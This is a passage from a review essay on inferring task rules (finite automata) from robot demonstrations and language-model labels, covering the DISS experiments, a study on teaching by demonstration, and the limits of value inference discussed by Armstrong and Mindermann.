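| Two complete demonstrations | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One unfinished demonstration, two clauses known | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Even these times make DISS look better than it is, because planning takes most of the time and DISS often proposes a DFA it has already planned for, whereas enumeration keeps moving to new ones. The researchers therefore preferred to count iterations.

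Vazquez-Chanlatte reran the experiments for the thesis and took the median of five runs at each setting of β. When β was low enough to focus the search on the largest gradients, DISS needed 10 to 30 iterations in the first experiment and one or two in the second, where enumeration needed 13. Search became less efficient as β rose, which is good evidence that the gradient helps. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The rerun gave description length only a fiftieth of its earlier weight relative to surprise, and its second experiment also supplied two examples of success. The rerun also occasionally dropped old labels and added a special step for colours that appear only in failures.

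The second problem was small enough for enumeration to succeed in 13 tries. All of this evidence comes from one grid, four colours and at most two demonstrations. The best DFAs captured the drying requirement but differed from the true rule in what they allowed after recharging, partly because the demonstrations didn't contain enough information to determine that part of the rule.

### Several small automata instead of one

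A task made of several separate requirements can need a large DFA, because one machine has to track every combination of progress on them. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) learn a set of small DFAs instead. A sequence passes only if every machine accepts it, so only one of them has to reject any given negative example. In their illustration, an agent must see one colour before another and, independently, a third before a fourth. Two small machines express this, while the equivalent single DFA has nine states.

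"Smallest" is ambiguous when there are several machines. A pair of machines with three states each is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than a pair with two and four states. The algorithm therefore returns every combination of sizes in which no machine can be made smaller without making another larger.

When the researchers put this learner inside DISS and repeated the grid example, it found three machines that together captured the task exactly, which the single DFA had not done. The search took about as long as before and used fewer than 60 labelled examples. The improvement probably comes from the change in what counts as simple, since using separate machines gives a rule with several independent clauses a short description. That should help when a task has this structure, but one grid example is not enough to tell how often real tasks do.

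The 2022 learner stores its examples in a tree with a separate node for every prefix, so the tree grows quickly. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) merge many of those nodes, using an automaton whose states can mean "accept", "reject" or "don't care". They keep the rejecting nodes separate because different DFAs may need to reject different sequences, and merging the nodes could allow a sequence that should be rejected to be accepted. On 1,090 test problems with four symbols, the 2022 tool found a set of four DFAs within ten minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory in 85 cases, while the new tool succeeded in all 1,090. On problems that took both tools at least five seconds, the new tool was between 1.4 and 80 times faster.

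Meng and colleagues worked only with labelled examples, but DISS can use any learner that takes such examples. A faster learner would probably speed DISS up only a little at present, since Lauffer and colleagues found that DISS spends most of its time working out which examples to label. Faster learning would matter more for tasks that need many more labels than the grid task does.

### Getting labels from a language model

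Labels can also come from a written description of the task. In *L∗LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) have a language model read such a description and answer questions about single sequences, such as whether "blue, yellow" is acceptable. They had first asked the model for a complete DFA, but the results had little to do with the task. A fixed grammar forces each response to end in "yes", "no" or "unsure".

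To choose a question, the learner finds two small DFAs that fit all the labels so far and asks about a sequence that only one of them accepts. A "yes" or "no" eliminates one of the two, and after "unsure" the learner asks another question. DISS then compares the resulting DFA with the demonstrations and adds its own labels, which affect the next round of questions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) continues research on choosing questions this way.

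The experiments used the same grid task with two demonstrations. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from December 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. The researchers allowed between 0 and 32 questions per DISS iteration and tested descriptions with and without the drying rule. With no questions, DISS ran alone and never reached an energy as low as the true rule's before it ran out of iterations. More questions generally led to lower energy. Many runs found exactly the right DFA, and others found one that was almost indistinguishable from it on that grid.

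Allowing "unsure" clearly helped. Without that option, the language model often expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave an unfounded answer, which could add needless states to the DFA. The effect was largest when the researchers replaced their learner with L∗, the 1987 algorithm that gave the method its name. L∗ queries the language model to fill in each transition, whether or not the answers would separate the small DFAs still being considered, so the model has more chances to give a harmful answer. L∗ also can't handle "unsure", so the researchers converted those answers to "no". Their own learner did as well as L∗ or better in every condition, and it did only slightly worse when the description omitted the drying rule, because DISS could recover that rule from the detour.

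Even with all three rules in the description, the search needed 5 to 15 DISS iterations to find a good DFA. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that the description wasn't enough and that demonstrations add something useful. But the description stated the whole task, so the extra iterations may mostly have corrected Mixtral's mistakes in applying it. A current model would probably make far fewer mistakes. The condition with the missing rule is therefore better evidence for combining the two sources, because there the demonstrations supply a rule that the description omits. A language model might also fill such a gap from common sense, such as by assuming that a robot should avoid lava. The researchers expect this to cause errors when a task has unusual or counter-intuitive rules, and suggest that demonstrations could then correct them.

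## What demonstrations leave undecided, and what this means for inferring human values

The best single DFAs that DISS found differed from the true rule in what they allowed after recharging, and more searching would not have resolved the difference. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of it to the grid. With a limit of 15 steps, the episode is effectively over once the robot reaches the leftmost recharge tile. DFAs that differ only in what they allow after that therefore predict practically the same behaviour, and many of them had exactly the same energy. Lauffer and colleagues later found the exact rule, probably because they used a different prior rather than better evidence.

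### Rules that produce the same behaviour

If two rules predict the same behaviour in some environment, every demonstration there is equally likely under both, so no number of those demonstrations can change the odds the prior gave them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a task that includes avoiding lava, demonstrated in a world without lava.

In that world, the prior leads the learner to favour the shorter rule, which is the one without the lava clause. Suppose the clause adds 20 to the description length. With the weights in the 2021 paper, the rule without the clause would be about 485 million times as probable as the rule with it. With the weights in the thesis, the factor is 1.5. Neither number reflects any evidence about lava. If a robot used the shorter rule on a grid with lava, the rule would not require it to avoid the lava.

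Similar rules can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose the true rule gives a certain move a probability of 0.55, another rule gives it 0.50, and the two agree about everything else. It then takes about 920 demonstrations on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the true rule.

Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests that a learner could keep a distribution over rules instead of returning only the best one. A user could then ask whether the demonstrations imply that the robot should avoid red tiles, and the answer would take every plausible rule into account. This calls for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample rules in proportion to their probability. DISS is hard to adapt to this because the standard method needs a known, non-zero chance of undoing each step, and the labels that DISS accumulates often make it impossible to return to the previous rule. If the demonstrations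 came from a world without lava, even a perfect sampler would only reproduce the prior about lava. Sampling would be more useful where the demonstrations support several rules about equally and those rules disagree about something important.

### Choosing demonstrations that teach

A demonstrator who knows which rules a learner might confuse can choose demonstrations that separate them. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis builds on Mark Ho's work on "showing versus doing", which found that human teachers favour demonstrations that would lead a learner to the right goal. For a true rule φ, the showing teacher picks a set of demonstrations Ξ with probability proportional to

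Pr(Ξ | φ) · Pr(φ) / Σ Pr(Ξ | φ′) · Pr(φ′),

where the sum runs over all candidate rules φ′. This is the probability that the learner would give to φ after seeing Ξ.

For example, suppose the learner thinks the rule is equally likely to include the drying clause or not. A direct route over dry land has probability 0.30 under either version, so seeing it leaves the learner's confidence in the clause at 50 per cent. A detour through water and then over a drying tile has probability 0.05 with the clause and 0.001 without it, so seeing it raises that confidence to 98 per cent. Someone just doing the task would take the direct route six times as often as the detour, but someone trying to teach the rule would prefer the detour.

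The sum covers infinitely many DFAs, so Vazquez-Chanlatte uses a loop that gathers the important rivals:

1. Sample some demonstrations from the model of an agent pursuing the true rule.
2. Run DISS on them and add the most probable rules it finds to a list of rivals.
3. Search for new demonstrations that make the true rule stand out from everything on the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new demonstrations.

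Step 3 uses simulated annealing, which cuts a demonstration at a random point, samples a new successful ending, and can also change where the robot starts. In the experiments, the loop produced two demonstrations per task. It added two rivals per round and ran for up to three rounds, stopping early if DISS found the correct DFA or 15 minutes had passed.

The resulting demonstrations make use of the wind. When a robot slips into water and then detours to dry off, the detour reveals the drying rule, and the slip shows that the robot wasn't trying to get wet. Ordinary demonstrations usually conveyed which colours the robot must visit or avoid, but gave little evidence of conditional rules.

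This can fail by making the teacher look aimless. The formula gives higher scores to demonstrations that are more likely under the true rule than under its rivals, even if they are unlikely under all of them. Vazquez-Chanlatte describes a robot that could pace back and forth along a corridor of water tiles to emphasise that it never enters some other colour. A person watching might not realise that it was going anywhere. A designer can give more weight to how predictable the demonstrations are under the true rule, or model a learner who is also estimating the teacher's competence. The implementation instead includes rivals that accept everything or nothing. Both predict random behaviour, so the teacher has to look purposeful to stand out from them.

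Near-duplicates of the true rule cause a different failure. The search in step 3 minimises

ln Σ exp(U(φ, Ξ) − U(φ′, Ξ)),

where U is the energy and the sum runs over the list, including φ itself. If the list contains only φ and a rival whose energy is higher by 1, ruling out the rival completely lowers this quantity by 0.31. If the list also contains 19 rules that are practically equivalent to φ, the improvement shrinks to 0.02, and the teacher has little incentive to bother. Vazquez-Chanlatte proposes merging rules whose predicted policies are almost the same everywhere.

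The teaching algorithm also can't add lava to a world that has none, because it chooses the starting tile and the route but not the map. It needs the true rule as input, so it is a way to explain a specification that somebody already has. A human teacher needs no written rule, but one who deliberately steps into water to show what happens next violates DISS's assumption that the demonstrator is simply doing the task.

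### The online study

Vazquez-Chanlatte tested the teaching algorithm on 250 people recruited on the online platform Prolific. They learned that a robot on a windy grid followed some number of rules, each of which was to go to a colour, avoid a colour, or go to one colour after touching another. Each participant saw either only showing demonstrations or only doing demonstrations, without knowing which. For each of five tasks, they watched the animations, described the rules and then labelled five colour sequences as good or bad. Their score was the fraction they labelled correctly, so guessing would give 0.5 on average. The colours were pink, blue, brown and turquoise, chosen to avoid associations such as red with danger.

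| Tasks | Kind of rule | Effect of showing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Visit two colours in order and avoid others | No significant change |
| 4 and 5 | Reach one colour, avoid another, and make a detour if a third is touched | Scores shifted upwards |
| 1 | Reach one colour, with two different triggers for the same detour | Unclear, with more variable scores |

Vazquez-Chanlatte plots the group averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals but does not give their values in the text. The scale of the plot suggests that every average was below about 0.8, so many participants made mistakes even with good demonstrations. The first task probably needed a third demonstration, because two were not enough to show both triggers and the route with neither. The algorithm has no principled way to choose the number of demonstrations.

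The pattern makes sense, because the showing and doing demonstrations for tasks 2 and 3 looked much alike. But the positive result comes from two tasks with the same logical form and one small set of demonstrations for each. More participants would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show whether the method works for other rules. Participants also knew in advance what kinds of rule were possible, which prevents many misunderstandings that a less prepared observer might have.

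### From robot tasks to human values

The Berkeley papers make only a modest connection to AI safety. In the 2018 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that people are bad at foreseeing when a numerical reward will have unintended consequences, and they cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, on why this matters. They also cite "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" (2016), by Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, on the use of formal methods in planning and verification. That paper cites earlier Berkeley work on extracting requirements from models of control systems. None of this is a claim that the method can infer human values, and Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis disclaims any deep insight into "complex agents such as humans".

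*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Seshia but not Vazquez-Chanlatte, suggests a more ambitious use for learned specifications. It proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. This approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification that doesn't differ substantially from what its designers intended. "Never harm a human", for instance, requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Because of such difficulties, they suggest using several specifications, or a distribution of them, which could be learned.

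Specification inference looks like a natural candidate for that process, but if the learner has dropped the lava clause, a verifier can correctly certify a robot that drives through lava. Requiring the robot to satisfy every rule consistent with the demonstrations would help, because those rules include "recharge and avoid lava" as well as "recharge". But the robot would also have to avoid any harmless new colour, and if every route crossed one, it could do nothing acceptable. Someone therefore still has to decide which untested rules to enforce.

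Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to reflect society's tolerance for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Demonstrations of a task come from one agent at a time, and the Berkeley method cannot combine the preferences of people who want different things. Requiring the robot to satisfy all their rules at once works only if the rules are compatible.

### Separating goals from irrationality

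A demonstration in a world with lava could resolve the ambiguity about the lava clause. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no further observation can resolve. The paper splits an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, and has to find the R and p that produced that policy.

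Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits. For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

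- The agent wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy.
- The agent is perfectly rational and wants only to take exactly the actions it takes.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions and always does the opposite of what it wants.

The policy can be computed from any correct pair of planner and reward, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Once the policy is known, each absurd pair takes only a few extra lines of code, so it can't be much more complex than the simplest correct pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable account of someone's wants from its exact opposite. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the account people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones,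 because it has to specify the size of every human bias in every situation.

The reversal has an exact counterpart in the Berkeley model. Replacing a rule φ with its negation and the rationality coefficient λ with −λ changes the value at the end of an episode from λφ to −λ(1 − φ), which equals λφ − λ. This subtracts the same constant from every outcome, so the agent's choices stay the same. An agent trying to recharge therefore behaves exactly like one that is trying not to recharge and is reliably bad at it.

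The Berkeley researchers exclude the second agent by assumption. The 2018 score rules out demonstrators who do worse than chance, and the DISS experiments fix λ at 10. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone, but they accept that inference needs some. It is reasonable to assume that an operator showing a robot how to recharge is trying to succeed. The assumption is much less safe for someone who keeps smoking or never saves for retirement, because people dispute whether such behaviour reflects the person's values.

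Fixing the planner also rules out the three absurd explanations, because only the rule can vary and a rule that copies every action is long. But a fixed planner can't account for a demonstrator's habits, so the rule has to. The Berkeley model treats mistakes as random, but human mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated suboptimal actions can distort an inference that assumes random noise.

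Vazquez-Chanlatte doesn't cite their paper but defends the model against the objection that people don't behave this way. The causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case log loss, which is the expected number of bits needed to record the agent's actions. The worst case covers every way of acting that satisfies the rule at the assumed rate without foreseeing chance events. Vazquez-Chanlatte concludes in the thesis that it doesn't matter whether the agent is human or plans with a slightly different model of the world, and that the guarantee will "(hopefully) paper over" such differences.

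That guarantee is useful for predicting someone whose rule is already known, but it gives much less protection when the rule has to be inferred. Suppose two routes satisfy the true rule equally well and a person always takes the left one out of habit. The model gives each route a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2 per trip. The guarantee still holds, because no demonstrator with the same success rate could make the loss worse. But a rival rule that requires the left route predicts the trips almost perfectly, and after ten trips the data favour it by about 1,000 to 1. A strong enough prior for simple rules could outweigh this evidence at first, but not after enough further trips.

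Better models of the demonstrator would help. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and others that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions a machine could be given. A learner with a better model of the demonstrator could explain the left-hand route as a habit, but it would then need a way to tell habits from rules.

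### Vocabulary, dynamics and scale

In all the grid experiments, the researchers give the learner its vocabulary, which consists of the four tile colours. If the demonstrator were avoiding steep tiles, the learner could express this only through colours that happened to match steepness, and its rule would fail wherever they didn't. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues list larger vocabularies as future work. The difficulty is greater for human values, because the hard part is often defining words such as "harm".

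The learner also needs a model of how the world works. On the grid, this model includes the wind, so the learner can recognise an unintended step into water. If the model left out the wind and the learner saw only the robot's positions, it would have to interpret the slip as deliberate. Vazquez-Chanlatte argues that DISS should work with approximate planners, including neural networks that learn without an explicit model of the world, because DISS mainly needs to find the most surprising moment in a demonstration. The same reasoning suggests that DISS could handle continuous movement, since it uses the planner's predictions only along the demonstrated paths. The thesis leaves both extensions to future work.

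The 2018 and DISS experiments do not use recorded human behaviour either. The 2018 paper describes an imagined human operator, and DISS learned from example paths that the researchers supplied. The people in the online study were learners, not demonstrators. The thesis opens with a much harder case, in which a car at a busy intersection has to work out what a pedestrian intends and what the pedestrian assumes about the traffic. The learner would have to handle people's habits and mistaken beliefs, as well as features of the street that nobody had thought to include in its vocabulary.
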